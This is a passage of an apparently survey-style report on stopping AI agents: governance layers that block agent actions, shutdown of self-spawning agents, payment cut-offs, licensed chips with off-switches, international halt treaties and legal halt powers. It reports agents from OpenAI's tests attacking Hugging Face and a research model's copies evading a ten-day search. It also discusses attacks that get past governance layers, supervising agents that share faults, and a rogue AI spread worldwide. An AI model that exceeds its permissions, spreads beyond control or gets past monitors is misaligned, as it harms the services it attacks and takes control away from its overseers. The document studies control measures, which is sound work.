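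They ran two simulations with three openly available models, DeepSeek-R1, Llama-3 and Qwen-3. In one, a team of agents wrote essays on controversial topics under eight rules. In the other, agents traded shares using historical prices under five rules, including a ban on short selling and a limit of 5 percent of the portfolio's value on any single position. Each simulation ran without supervision, then with the layer, and then with both the layer and deliberately hostile agents.

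With the layer on, it blocked 33 of the agents' 42 trades, all for exceeding the 5 percent limit. When the researchers added hostile behaviour, it blocked 693 trades and allowed 7. The rules worked as written, but the paper's claim that the layer preserved the agents' productivity is hard to accept when it stopped almost four-fifths of ordinary trades. A firm with that result would need to correct its agents' instructions before it could rely on the agents. The average trust score fell only from 0.673 to 0.639 when the hostile agents arrived, so staff watching the average alone could easily have missed them.

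The essay test was less encouraging, with only one supervised essay meeting the standard, a pass rate of 6.7 percent. A program can compare a trade with a cash balance, but a fixed pattern probably cannot detect an invented fact, which one of the essay rules prohibits.

The researchers also compared their layer with three alternatives:

| Method | Blocked actions that were harmful | Harmful actions blocked |
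|---|---|---|
| Keyword filter | 78 percent | 70 percent |
| Model trained to follow written principles | 84 percent | 80 percent |
| OpenAI's moderation tool | 89 percent | 85 percent |
| Governance-as-a-Service | 95 percent | 90 percent |

The comparison favours the new layer because the researchers wrote its rules for these simulations. OpenAI's tool screens for material such as hate speech and violence, so nobody would expect it to recognise an oversized share purchase.

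Gaurav and colleagues then tried three kinds of attack on the layer, with 100 attempts of each. Between 35 and 50 percent succeeded at first, and between 10 and 20 percent succeeded after they improved the rules. They used the same attempts both times, so the improvement may not carry over to attacks they had not studied.

The paper is also inconsistent about its strictest rules. In the main text, the layer blocks every coercive violation, however trusted the agent is, but in an appendix table, a highly trusted agent gets only a warning. A company would have to resolve this before using the layer for anything dangerous. It would also have to measure how much the layer slows its agents, which the researchers did not do.

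### NetX and the separation of powers

Gaurav and colleagues put the rules, the checks and the penalties in one layer, which leaves its owner with a great deal of control. Ruan (2026), in *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract*, would divide those jobs, as a constitution divides a government. Ruan objects that in existing systems an agent can plan its work, carry it out and judge the result, and calls this a "logic monopoly". The proposed NetX system has three branches:

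- **Legislation** sets the task and its limits, and stores them in smart contracts, which are programs that run automatically on a blockchain.
- **Execution** carries out the task inside protected hardware, where an agent can work only within those limits.
- **Adjudication** independently checks the result before anyone receives it or any irreversible action takes place.

In principle each branch limits the others. The agent doing the work cannot loosen its own rules, and its work has no effect until a separate checker accepts it. Disputes go to a "Judicial DAO", an organisation that makes decisions through rules written in software. Agents put down a deposit in NetX's own digital currency. If an agent breaks the rules, the system can take its deposit and suspend payments to it. After a failure, the rule-making branch updates the rules for everyone.

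This design responds to a weakness in OpenAI's arrangement, in which the company both ran its cyber tests and judged the June alert about them. But a separate adjudicator would still have needed to understand what the agents were doing, and OpenAI's own staff did not understand it.

Ruan illustrates the system with a "design-level" case study in which agents settle a securities transaction between countries with different currencies and regulators. It shows how the parts are supposed to fit together, but it cannot measure how long the adjudicators would take or how many bad transactions they would catch. The paper is unreviewed and comes from the NetX Foundation, which would benefit if other companies adopted its blockchain and currency.

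The comparison with government has limits too. Courts and legislatures restrain each other partly because different people with different interests run them. Three software branches that use the same AI model might all make the same mistake. Smart contracts that nobody can alter also can't be corrected quickly if the original limits were wrong. Ruan acknowledges that more work is needed on why participants should accept the system's decisions as legitimate. A hospital that lost an important agent would probably want a court to hear its complaint, whatever the Judicial DAO decided.

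### Agents that cross organisational boundaries

An Australian government department commissioned a study of what happens when one organisation's agents start dealing with another's. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, distinguish three situations by how much common authority the agents have over them:

| Situation | Example | Who can act |
|---|---|---|
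| Singular governance | An insurer's agents process its own claims | The insurer, across the whole system |
| Federated governance | Several firms' agents trade in one marketplace | Each firm over its own agents, and the marketplace under agreed rules |
| Open environments | Agents deal with strangers on the public internet | No central authority |

The report draws on existing research and industry advice to offer a framework for choosing controls. It does not present a product or an experiment. It mainly concludes that a company loses control step by step as its agents move from the first situation to the third, so safeguards that work inside the company may fail outside it. OpenAI's agents made that move in a few days during the Hugging Face attack.

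Reid and colleagues also warn of agents that copy themselves or take over shared infrastructure. Stopping one agent does little good if it has already started ten more. Three controls target this problem.

Recursive shutdown stops an agent, every agent it started, every agent those agents started, and so on. The software needs a record of which agent started which, and the links in an agent's ID could provide it. It should first prevent all these agents from starting new ones, or their number will keep growing during the shutdown. It then has to bring each agent to a safe stopping point, in an order that does not leave part of a job running without the rest.

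A lifespan makes an agent stop after a set time unless someone renews its permission. As with fail-safe valves in a chemical plant, losing contact leads to a stop. If every copy of OpenAI's research model had needed fresh permission each day, the last one might have stopped by itself, without a ten-day search. The drawback is that a useful agent will also stop if the person who renews its permission is on holiday.

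A population cap limits how many agents can run at once. If each new agent starts two others, the tenth round alone adds 1,024 agents, which could be far too many for staff to examine. A cap of fifty would stop this growth in the fifth round. But a cap has to be higher than the number of agents a company legitimately needs. OpenAI had deliberately launched tens of thousands, and a cap high enough to allow that would also leave room for many unwanted agents.

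All three controls are fairly easy to impose when one company owns everything. In a shared marketplace, a recursive shutdown might reach an agent belonging to another firm, and that firm would want a reason to comply. On the open internet, nobody can cap the number of agents because nobody can count them. A family tree of the agents would also have been a poor guide to who took part in the Hugging Face attack, because most of the participants had joined through a message board. They came from OpenAI's tests, but so did thousands of agents that never took part.

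### Cutting agents off from money

Payment companies could sometimes cut off an agent that its owner cannot or will not stop. *Could financial infrastructure be used to govern AI agents?* argues that withdrawing an agent's access to networks such as Visa, SWIFT and Stripe could serve as a de facto kill switch. Peter Denton, who works in payments at the Bank of England, wrote the article for the Bank's staff blog, which does not represent the Bank's policy.

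Denton's argument begins with what an agent can do with a budget, such as hire people, buy advertising or rent more computers. Most payments pass through a few companies, which can see and refuse transactions. Those companies already have to do this to enforce sanctions and prevent money laundering, so regulators would be extending a familiar system.

The article suggests registering the digital wallets that agents control, limiting how much they can spend or on what, and flagging unusual transactions for review. Authorities could also set up in advance a power to refuse an agent's payments in high-risk situations. People would remain as free to spend as they are now. Regulators could relax the restrictions later if agents turned out to be less dangerous than feared, and restoring an agent's access would be quicker than rebuilding a data centre or recovering a deleted model.

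Cryptocurrency is the obvious difficulty, since an agent could hold it without a bank account. Denton replies that most work and goods are still paid for through regulated finance, and that an agent must usually exchange its cryptocurrency for ordinary money. Regulators can watch the exchanges. Denton also predicts that even decentralised networks will come to depend on a few large companies, but concedes that cryptocurrency could become more independent of banks and that regulators might then need other tools.

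Denton goes too far in claiming that AI systems without financial access cannot act at a meaningful scale. Hundreds of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face from computers that other people were already paying for, so freezing the agents' payments would have achieved nothing. Cloud companies often bill after use, so an agent could keep running for some time after losing its funds.

A payment block is more useful against agents that do harm by spending money, such as those that run scams or buy things their owners do not want. Denton mentions a journalist whose shopping agent spent $31 on a dozen eggs without asking for confirmation. A spending cap or an approval step would have prevented that without shutting anything down. As people delegate more purchases, an agent's payments will become harder to tell from its owner's, and a mistaken block could leave someone unable to pay the rent.

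### Delay and false alarms

Every check takes time, and an agent may perform thousands of actions in a single job. *AgentTrust* (2026) compares several methods of checking agents' actions on 300 test scenarios. A list of fifty forbidden patterns took 0.05 milliseconds per action but gave the right verdict 49.3 percent of the time. A language model acting as a judge was right 82.3 percent of the time but took 1,345 milliseconds per action. Over 1,000 actions, the list would add 0.05 seconds and the judge more than 22 minutes.

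Designers usually combine these checks. Fast rules can block plainly forbidden actions, and the slower judge then examines what remains. Exempting harmless steps, such as reading a public web page, saves more time. The network-wide system in the online shop took 127 milliseconds from start to finish in a typical case, so a thorough check can be faster than a language model. Human approval takes far longer than any of these, and only makes sense before actions that are serious or hard to reverse.

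False alarms are a harder problem because serious violations are rare. Suppose agents perform a million actions, of which 100 are harmful. A checker that catches 90 percent of the harmful actions and wrongly flags 1 percent of the harmless ones would raise about 10,000 alarms, and fewer than one in a hundred would be genuine. The 95 percent figure for Governance-as-a-Service came from a test with far more misbehaviour than a well-run business should have, so it gives little indication of how many false alarms such a business would get.

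Badly written rules make this worse. An example rule in the Governance-as-a-Service paper searches for the words "racist", "hate" and "discriminate" to find hate speech, so it would flag an essay condemning racist laws. Gaurav and colleagues recommend testing rules in an isolated environment before using them and letting users ask for a human review.

People also start to ignore warnings when most of them are false. Chan and colleagues compare this to internet users who never read the terms of service. An operator can reduce interruptions by issuing a warning or slowing an agent down when the evidence is weak, and reserving full halts for actions that could do serious damage. However, some harmful actions will then go ahead with only a warning.

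### Agents outside the layer

An interception program controls only the actions that pass through it. A criminal running an open-weight model on a private computer has no reason to install one, and a company may not know about every agent its employees use.

Services can protect themselves from agents they don't supervise. A bank or website can refuse an agent's requests, limit how often it makes them or demand an ID. Companies that deal with a privately run agent can also report what it does to them, and these reports may be the only information anyone gets about it. These measures are less precise than stopping an action at its source, and they put some of the burden on businesses that did nothing wrong. But they don't depend on the agent's owner, so they belong in any outer layer that has to deal with uncooperative people.

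### Supervisors with the same faults

Some researchers want AI agents to supervise other agents, because people cannot read everything that a large network produces. *The Agent Behavior* (Zhang, Yan and colleagues, 2025) proposes specialised agents that would monitor others from the start of a task to the end. Its case studies compare how people and agents approach security work, which helps distinguish agents from people but does not establish that one agent can reliably control another.

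The proposal also assumes that agents strictly follow their programmed policies and keep complete records of their decisions. OpenAI's agents did neither consistently. A supervising agent that runs on the same model as the agents below it may misunderstand the same instruction or accept the same false message, which makes it a poor independent check on them.

Fixed rules, such as spending limits, are the best protection where they are practical, because they do not share a language model's weaknesses. For decisions that need judgment, an operator can use a model from a different developer and have people check a sample of its work. Using a different developer's model reduces the risk of a shared fault but does not remove it, because developers train their models in similar ways on much of the same text.

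Developers also seem to rarely describe independent checks on their agents. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (Shi and DiFranzo, 2026) examined 63 public papers and documents about AI agents. Of these, 40 clearly showed how agents used tools, but only 4 described a clearly independent check on the results, and only 2 clearly explained how to recover from a mistaken action. Developers may have controls that they do not publish, so these counts don't measure how many systems lack them. But a customer comparing products would often have no way to find out.

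### Who controls the rule file

Anyone who can edit the rules controls what every agent under the layer may do. A careless change could block all of a company's agents within seconds, and a malicious one could let a dangerous action through. The file that holds the rules therefore needs at least as much protection as the agents' passwords, and no supervised agent should be able to change it.

Inside one company, ordinary precautions can do much of this. Two people can approve each change, and the software can keep old versions that staff can quickly restore. A permanent log should record who changed a rule and why. The risks are larger when one company supplies the layer to many others. Its mistakes would affect all of them at once, and it could block a competitor's agents while claiming to act for safety.

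Control over payments raises the same question on a national scale. Denton suggests that a central bank could handle emergencies that threaten financial stability while consumer regulators register agents' wallets, or a new authority could do both. Either arrangement would give institutions a halting power that may never appear in an AI law.

An owner whose agent has been blocked needs to know which rule applied, who wrote it and where to complain. Only 1 of the 63 documents that Shi and DiFranzo examined clearly described a way to challenge an agent's action. A supplier could provide a way to do so fairly easily by attaching the rule's author and a contact address to every block, and by naming somebody outside the team that wrote the rule to hear the complaint.

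## Off-switches in chips and an international halt

Supervising software cannot stop agents whose owners refuse to install it, but those agents still need chips, and only a few companies can make the many specialised chips that large models require. Some researchers therefore want chips that stop working unless an authority keeps renewing their permission to run. Others want governments to combine such chips with inspections and export controls to halt dangerous AI development worldwide.

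### How a chip can require a licence

The most detailed design comes from Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*. He would scatter thousands of tiny circuits, called security blocks, across an AI chip. Each block would control a simple operation that the chip cannot do without, such as adding numbers or directing data left or right. It would also hold an allowance, which is the number of operations it will still permit. The allowance is zero when the chip powers on, and the owner has to obtain a licence to raise it:

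1. The block generates a long random number.
2. The chip's owner sends the number to an authoriser, such as a national regulator or a group of governments.
3. If the authoriser approves, it uses a secret key to sign a licence for that number and sends the licence back.
4. The block checks the signature against a public key built into its circuitry. If the signature is genuine, the block adds a fixed amount to its allowance.

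Each operation reduces the allowance by one. When the allowance reaches zero, the block stops working and the chip's calculations fail. The random number prevents an owner from reusing a licence. Even after 36 trillion licences, the chance that a new number matches an earlier one is about one in 10<sup>25</sup>.

A chip that loses contact with the authoriser therefore stops once its allowance runs out. Petrie chose this arrangement because nobody can reliably send an "off" signal to an offline chip in an unknown place. It also deters theft, since unplugging a chip wipes out its remaining allowance.

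A block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would use about 0.5 percent of the 80 billion transistors in an Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip. An attacker would have to disable most of the blocks without damaging the circuits beside them. Petrie mainly wants to defeat a secret project with a billion dollars that is trying to unlock at least 10,000 chips.

Halting a chip this way is slow, because the authoriser must refuse the next licence and wait for the current allowance to run out. Petrie suggests licences that last for days, so that a broken connection does not interrupt legitimate work. OpenAI's agents had access to Hugging Face's confidential data for only about two days, so such a licence could have outlasted the attack. Hourly licences would stop chips sooner, but a short failure at the authoriser would halt every customer's chips.

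Petrie's basic switch also cannot distinguish one job from another, so refusing a licence would stop everything on the chip, including work for customers unconnected to the emergency. He suggests that later versions could license only particular models or tasks.

### What engineers could build now

Nobody has manufactured Petrie's design or tested it against physical attack. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, reviewed twenty ways of governing AI through hardware and graded how close each is to practical use:

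| Readiness | Examples |
|---|---|
| Usable now | Cloud companies' records, inspections of data centres, suspension of cloud accounts, export controls |
| Near-term | Identity checks on cloud customers, a register of chips, software that verifies a chip's location |
| Needs research and development | Off-switches, tamper-resistant meters for a chip's computing work |
| Speculative | Training runs that start only when several parties approve them with their keys |

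The grades are Ansari's own judgments from published work, and chipmakers or intelligence agencies may have made more progress in private. Ansari cites an estimate that mechanisms built into chips would take between eighteen months and four years to develop, and another four years to spread widely. If work began now, off-switches might not cover most AI computing until sometime between 2032 and 2034. Governments may find it harder to impose them by then, because they can do so only while a few companies make nearly all advanced chips. Ansari expects that concentration to weaken sometime between about 2032 and 2036.

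A quicker option would use security features that chips already have. Ansari describes a RAND proposal in which a chip falls to 1 percent of its normal performance when its licence expires. Intel already sells a product that unlocks processor features in a similar way. Petrie has proposed a version that runs in firmware, the software built into a device. But these approaches depend on a few components, so one flaw could unlock many chips. The H100's existing protections also do little against an owner who can physically tamper with it.

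Ansari doubts that 40,000 transistors are enough for a secure block, because it would also need defences against attackers who measure its power use or disturb its voltage. This is a reasonable doubt, but blocks five times as large would still take up only about 2.5 percent of an H100.

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025), by Petrie and three colleagues, proposes a more adaptable design. A guarded processor beside the AI chip would enforce detailed rules, such as a limit on the computing power used to train a model. The researchers sketch many possible rules but are "not entirely confident" that all of them would be feasible, "much less desirable".

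Regulators could achieve some of the same control without new chips. *Beyond Training* (2026) lists twenty ways to govern models in use and finds that twelve have a counterpart in hardware. For example, a company that hosts a model can limit how many requests the model answers, which has much the same effect as slowing the chip. But this requires the company's cooperation, while a licensed chip would slow down whether or not its owner agreed.

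### Older chips and copied models

A new chip design doesn't affect chips already in use. Petrie acknowledges that hardware takes years to design and make, and even longer to replace older hardware. A firmware update could add licensing to some existing chips, but owners who wanted to avoid control would have little reason to install it. Chips without licensing would probably also become more valuable once new chips required it.

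The switch also controls the chip and not the model, so copies of a published model would remain in circulation. A small model can run on an ordinary computer. Refusing licences might therefore stop law-abiding businesses while somebody with a copied model and a few old chips carried on.

Ansari also reports that start-ups have trained models with up to 10 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) on computers spread across continents and linked at ordinary internet speeds. Those models are small by current standards, and it is unclear whether the method can work for the most advanced models. For now, an off-switch would be most effective against large projects that need thousands of new chips in one place.

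### The chipmakers' objection

Nvidia, the largest maker of AI chips, opposes off-switches. In August 2025 its chief security officer, David Reber, wrote on the company's blog that a kill switch would give hackers and hostile governments a weakness to exploit. He compared the idea to the Clipper chip, an encryption device the US government promoted in the 1990s. The Clipper chip gave officials a way to decode private messages, and researchers soon found flaws in it.

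The Triton malware is a good example of the danger Reber described, since the intruders reached the safety equipment meant to protect the plant. Petrie replies that his main design keeps no secret on the chip, so an attacker who took one apart would find only a public key. The secret key would stay with the authoriser, which makes the authoriser a very attractive target. Someone who stole the key could license stolen chips indefinitely, and someone who destroyed every copy could permanently disable all the chips that relied on it.

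Petrie recommends keeping backups in several places and using different keys for different batches of chips. He accepts that a flaw in the blocks could stop legitimate work, although he expects chipmakers to manage this risk as they do with other components. But a company cannot replace faulty circuitry with a software update, so a serious mistake could affect a whole generation of chips.

Requiring several parties to sign each licence would protect against the theft of one key. It would also change who could cause a halt. If a licence needs *k* signatures out of *n*, then *n* − *k* + 1 refusals are enough to stop the chips. With five governments, the choices include:

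| Signatures needed | Refusals that would stop the chips | Stolen keys that would unlock them |
|---|---|---|
| 5 of 5 | 1 | 5 |
| 3 of 5 | 3 | 3 |
| 1 of 5 | 5 | 1 |

Requiring every government's approval gives the best protection against thieves, but it lets any one government switch off everyone's chips. A country that fears an American off-switch would be safer with majority approval, because no government could then cause or prevent a halt alone. Ansari notes that nobody has built a prototype for training runs that need several parties' approval, or settled what should happen when a party fails to respond.

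Chipmakers also worry about foreign sales. In July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged tracking and shutdown functions in its H20 chips. Nvidia denied the allegation, but even a suspected switch can damage a foreign customer's trust.

American companies disagree about whether location checks would also hurt sales. According to *Bill that would mandate AI chip location tracking gains industry support*, some industry groups feared they would, but companies that backed the checks disputed this in a letter. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, a campaign group, argues that officials could approve more exports if they had a way to detect smuggling.

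That argument is plausible for location checks but much weaker for off-switches. A buyer in Malaysia might agree to prove that a chip was still in the country but refuse to let the American government turn the chip off. That government has already used export controls to cut foreigners off from Claude Fable 5, so the buyer would have good reason to expect it to use an off-switch too.

### American chip-security legislation

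Congress has focused on locating chips rather than switching them off. Representative Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, and a House committee approved it by 42 votes to 0 on 26 March 2026, according to The Lobby News' *Chip Security Act*. The bill would make the Commerce Department require a way to verify an advanced chip's location before it is exported.

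Chipmakers would also have to report credible information about diverted chips, according to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*. The department would study further safeguards against theft and misuse. There is no off-switch in the published summaries, though the department might recommend one after its study.

One way to verify a chip's location is to time its replies to servers in known places. No signal travels faster than light, so a chip that replies within ten milliseconds must be less than 1,500 kilometres away. Ansari cites an estimate that a network of several dozen servers would cost less than $1 million over several years. Inspectors could use such a network to work out where to look for a chip, but not to stop it.

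By November the Senate had put the Chip Security Act and two other measures into its version of the annual defence bill, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026). The AI Overwatch Act would give Congress more control over exports of advanced chips, and the Match Act would press American allies to stop selling chipmaking equipment to China. The Trump administration had discussed all three with lawmakers but had not endorsed them.

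On 3 December Tim Scott, the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, agreed to include the three bills in the final defence package. Eastland reported the next day, in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*, that this was the last approval the bills needed from congressional leaders. Congress still had to pass the package, but it has passed a defence bill every year for half a century. In 2025 Nvidia and the White House persuaded lawmakers to drop another chip measure from that year's bill.

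According to Lau and colleagues, Nvidia has said it will require some overseas cloud providers to verify where its chips are. It announced this shortly before its chief executive was due to testify to Congress, amid allegations that Megaspeed, a large customer in Singapore, had helped supply restricted chips to China.

### The technical means of a coordinated halt

*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which predates these chip designs, called for a "symmetric international off-switch" that the United States, Britain, China and other countries would set up together. In *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025), Barnett, Scher and Abecassis worked out what governments would need for a coordinated halt. All three work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which regards advanced AI as a threat to human survival.

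They distinguish between training a model, adapting it afterwards (post-training) and running it (inference). If a dangerous model already exists, for instance, a ban on training comes too late and governments have to control how people run it. Their 35 interventions fall into six groups:

| Group | Interventions | What they can help restrict |
|---|---|---|
| Chip location | Track shipments, make chips report their location, gather chips in registered data centres, inspect and monitor those centres | Secret training and use of models |
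| Chip manufacturing | Watch for new factories, restrict equipment and materials, inspect factories or shut them down, check that new chips contain control mechanisms | Future training and use that would need more chips |
| Use of computing power | Set limits on capabilities and computing power, choose which data centres to monitor, control work at the data centre, in the chip or through software, restrict consumer chips, build chips that can run models but not train them efficiently | Training above a limit, and dangerous uses of finished models |
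| Monitoring of developers | Require reports, evaluate models, inspect safety and security, embed auditors, use AI auditors, spy on projects, protect whistleblowers | Hidden work on dangerous capabilities |
| Spread of models | Protect weights and research secrets, limit who can use or download a model, tie models to particular hardware, make models that resist retraining | Misuse by outsiders, and post-training of copied models |
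| Research | Track leading researchers, ban dangerous lines of research, monitor researchers' work, instruct AI models not to speed up AI research | Discoveries that make dangerous models cheaper to train |

Barnett and colleagues find no technological obstacle to 15 of the 35 interventions, including inspecting data centres and shutting down chip factories. Another 12 would need significant work, and 8, including controls inside chips, have no working prototype. Governments could therefore carry out a crude halt by switching off known data centres, long before they had licensed chips. Licensed chips would be more useful for a selective halt that stopped dangerous training but let a hospital keep using its existing model.

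These grades measure only technology. Tracking the whereabouts of leading AI researchers gets the top grade, but many democracies would struggle to justify it, and some researchers would probably resist.

Barnett and colleagues also propose a moratorium on making AI chips. Advanced chip factories are few, large and fragile, so rival states could easily check that production had stopped. The moratorium would leave existing chips running but prevent a rapid increase in their number. The paper cites forecasts that the world's AI computing power would grow tenfold in two years and a hundredfold by 2030, so a moratorium would achieve less the longer governments waited.

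### A draft agreement led by the United States and China

The same three researchers and a fourth colleague wrote a draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues), and presented it at a 2026 conference on safe and ethical AI. The treaty is meant to stop development of systems much more capable than people at every mental task.

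They first claim that nobody knows how to make such a system reliably share human aims. They cite a 2023 survey in which 38 percent of respondents at leading AI conferences saw at least a 10 percent chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction, if AI surpassed people at every task. They consider a 10 percent risk unacceptable and argue that one country cannot remove it alone. They estimate that an American pause would gain only about six months before a Chinese company caught up.

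The survey measures opinion about an event that has never happened, so it cannot establish the size of the risk. Someone who thinks the risk is far lower, or expects safety research to keep pace, could reasonably refuse to give up decades of progress. The argument for including other countries is stronger because it does not depend on the size of the risk. A halt that leaves out a capable rival will not stop that rival from building the same system.

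The draft sets limits by the number of computing operations used in training:

- Training above 10<sup>24</sup> operations would be illegal.
- Training between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup> operations would need approval and monitoring.
- Smaller training runs would need neither.

The upper limit is a hundredth of the FRONTIER Act's threshold. Training some existing open-weight models took more compute than that, including DeepSeek-R1, which used about four times the limit. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of sixteen H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored facility.

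Sixteen H100s, each performing 5 × 10<sup>14</sup> useful operations a second, would need about four years to reach the upper limit, but they could pass the lower one in about two weeks. The rule on chip numbers would make training beyond the upper limit very slow. It would not prevent smaller runs without the required approval, so the authorities would need other evidence to catch those.

The agreement would let people keep using existing models. OpenAI's agents ran on such models, so the agreement might not have stopped them from attacking Hugging Face unless monitors had decided that the cyber tests were an unacceptable use of the chips. The agreement mainly addresses future models, so governments would still need the power to shut down models already in use.

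### Checking compliance and responding to refusal

The United States and China would be the first members of the executive council governing the agreement, and could later admit other powerful states. Both could use their own intelligence agencies as well as the council's information, and the coalition would combine shipping records, electricity use, whistleblowers' reports and challenge inspections. Inspectors would at first have continuous physical access to the chips. Better mechanisms inside the chips could later reduce the number of inspections and allow more kinds of work.

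The International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear facilities, is the usual model for such a body. Ansari points out that it works with the consent of member states and cannot switch off a reactor remotely. Chips are harder to detect than nuclear material because they are not radioactive, and a stolen model is only a file. But a state that tampered with thousands of licensed chips would probably leave evidence, so inspectors could discover cheating even if the chips did not prevent it.

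If a company refused to comply, its own government could shut down its data centres. A state that stayed outside the agreement would be harder to deal with. Scher and colleagues propose first offering it security and access to AI infrastructure, then imposing economic sanctions if necessary. The coalition could also withhold chips and the equipment to make them. Ansari cites a study suggesting that overly strict export controls can backfire by encouraging a rival to develop its own industry sooner.

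*Superintelligence Strategy*, as summarised by Barnett and colleagues, proposes that states deter one another from dangerous AI projects by threatening to sabotage them. Such threats might work without a treaty, but the target could mistake sabotage for the start of a war.

Pressure of this kind would work best on smaller countries. If the United States or China withdrew, the other could not realistically force it to return. Verification would then serve mainly to warn that the agreement was failing. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that governments do not yet have the political will for such a treaty, and offer it as a long-term goal with intermediate steps.

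### An AI system outside anyone's control

Chip licences and treaties are meant to prevent an AI system from escaping control. Vermeer (2025), in *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, asks what the United States could do if prevention had failed. In his scenario, an AI system has spread across computers around the world, can keep running without human help and threatens humanity or the survival of the US government. He examines three measures that could, in theory, have worldwide effects and that one country might attempt at short notice:

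| Measure | Likely effect | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Electromagnetic pulses from nuclear explosions in space | Very uncertain, since buildings and modern electronics offer some protection | Massive damage to power and communications, and a risk of nuclear retaliation |
| A worldwide internet shutdown | Could slow the system's spread but would not remove it, and would probably be incomplete | Severe disruption to finance, public safety and other essential services |
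| Specialised AI programs that hunt the system or compete with it for computers | Speculative | People could lose control of these programs as well |

In a study for RAND, an American research organisation, Vermeer concludes that none of these measures is likely to be reliable. An internet shutdown could even hamper the response, because people would have to coordinate the system's removal without the internet. He recommends international planning before a crisis and emphasises prevention most.

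The study leaves out local measures, such as cutting the power to a data centre. Vermeer expects these to be better whenever officials can identify specific targets. In the attack on Hugging Face, officials could have known what to shut down only after somebody traced the attack to OpenAI. Participants in RAND's *Infinite Potential*, an exercise about a global cyberattack by rogue agents, also found they needed to know who or what was responsible before they could shape an international response.

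Even with better tracing, it would remain unclear whether a halt would work against a more capable system. According to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026), researchers do not yet know whether people could stop a system designed to evade them.

### The danger of a global halting authority

An authority that could halt AI development everywhere would be extremely powerful. Ansari warns that remote chip controls would give a few chip-producing countries, above all the United States, power over everyone who imports their chips. Established AI companies might also influence the rules to keep out competitors, and governments could use the rules to suppress academic or open-source research.

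The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues would keep the council small so that it could change the rules quickly, but most countries would then live under limits they had no vote on. A government in a trade dispute with both Washington and Beijing would have little protection if the council accused it of secret AI work.

Scher and colleagues admit that their plan creates some risk of authoritarian control but think the present race creates more. Barnett and colleagues argue that advanced AI could help a few people dominate everyone else through surveillance, and that governments would need much more intrusive controls if they waited until dangerous systems were in use. Both dangers are real, and nobody can measure them well enough to show which is greater.

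The danger from the authority depends heavily on what its switch can do. If it could only refuse permission for very large training runs, it would have limited influence over daily life, but with Petrie's basic switch it could stop every licensed chip in a country, including those in banks and hospitals. Licences for particular kinds of work would therefore limit abuse as well as disruption, though engineers have not yet built them.

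A misaligned AI system, one with aims its developers did not intend, might also use an off-switch against other AI activities. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) lists preventing this as an open problem. Hugging Face used AI models to detect and analyse the July attack. If such models ran on licensed chips, an attacker who took over the authoriser could shut them down first.

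## Who may order a halt, on what evidence and with what review

Somebody must decide when to use a chip licence, an export order or a stop button. The table compares ten arrangements for making that decision, some in force or already used and others only proposed. "Blank" means the law, bill, order or company rule does not settle the point.

| Power | Holder | Trigger | Reach | Time limit | Review | Restart conditions |
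|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable order, 2026 | US Commerce Secretary | Blank | Foreign users on paper, all users in practice | Blank | Blank | Blank |
| AI Kill Switch Act (bill) | US Homeland Security Secretary | A listed incident that has occurred | One company's models, in proportion to the incident | Blank | The secretary within five days, then a federal appeals court | Blank |
| California's plan, 2026 | The state | Compelling evidence of imminent catastrophe or a serious risk of lost control | The least restrictive measure that removes the threat | Until the imminent danger passes | A court can suspend the order | Partly blank |
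| EU AI Act, Article 93 | European Commission | A "necessary and appropriate" measure | The European market | Blank | A hearing, then the EU's courts | Blank |
| EU AI Act, Article 79 | National authorities | A system that endangers people and breaks the Act | One country's market, sometimes the whole EU's | Blank | The Commission, if it or another country objects | Compliance with the Act |
| South Korea, Article 60 | Head of any central agency | Urgent danger to life or health | Whichever developer, provider or user receives the request | Blank | Blank | Blank |
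| OpenAI's alert rule | On-call staff | A severe alert that staff cannot show to be false within thirty minutes | The activity behind the alert | Blank | Company committees | Case by case, with no published test |
| Senate bill S. 3480, 2010 | The president and a Homeland Security director | A national cyber emergency | Listed critical infrastructure | 30 days, renewable to 120 without Congress | Blank | Blank |
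| Clean Air Act order | Environmental Protection Agency | Imminent danger, if a lawsuit is impracticable | The source of the pollution | Sixty days | The courts, afterwards | Blank |
| Boeing 737 MAX grounding, 2019 | Federal Aviation Administration | Two crashes | Every 737 MAX in US airspace or flown by a US airline | Blank | The courts, afterwards | Specified corrections to each aircraft |

The restart column has some of the most important gaps. Only Article 79 and the 737 MAX grounding gave owners a definite way to get a system running again. Aviation regulators had an advantage because engineers could trace the crashes to a particular flight-control system, while an AI developer may not know why a model misbehaved. Even so, an authority that doesn't know what repair is needed can still say who will test it and by what date, which the Fable order, the AI Kill Switch Act and the Korean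 law do not require.

Only the Clean Air Act and the 2010 Senate bill set a time limit in days on a halt order. The government must justify keeping an order in force past its expiry date, whereas a company halted by an order with no expiry date must persuade the government to lift it.

None of the ten requires a judge to approve a halt before it begins. That is sensible in an emergency, but it means a court can shorten a wrongful halt, not prevent it. A quick hearing therefore helps the halted company more than a thorough one months later.

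Perez considers Vietnam's Law on Artificial Intelligence, in force since March 2026, the most complete national attempt to assign responsibility for stopping AI systems. After a serious incident, developers and providers must repair, suspend or recall the system and tell the authorities, and state agencies can also require a temporary suspension. If a system was already running when the law took effect, an agency can act before any incident if it finds that the system risks serious harm. China's 2026 rules on human-like chatbots require providers that stop a service because of a major security threat to store the relevant records. Perez found no other binding AI rule on what to preserve after a halt.

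### How often anyone stops a harmful AI system

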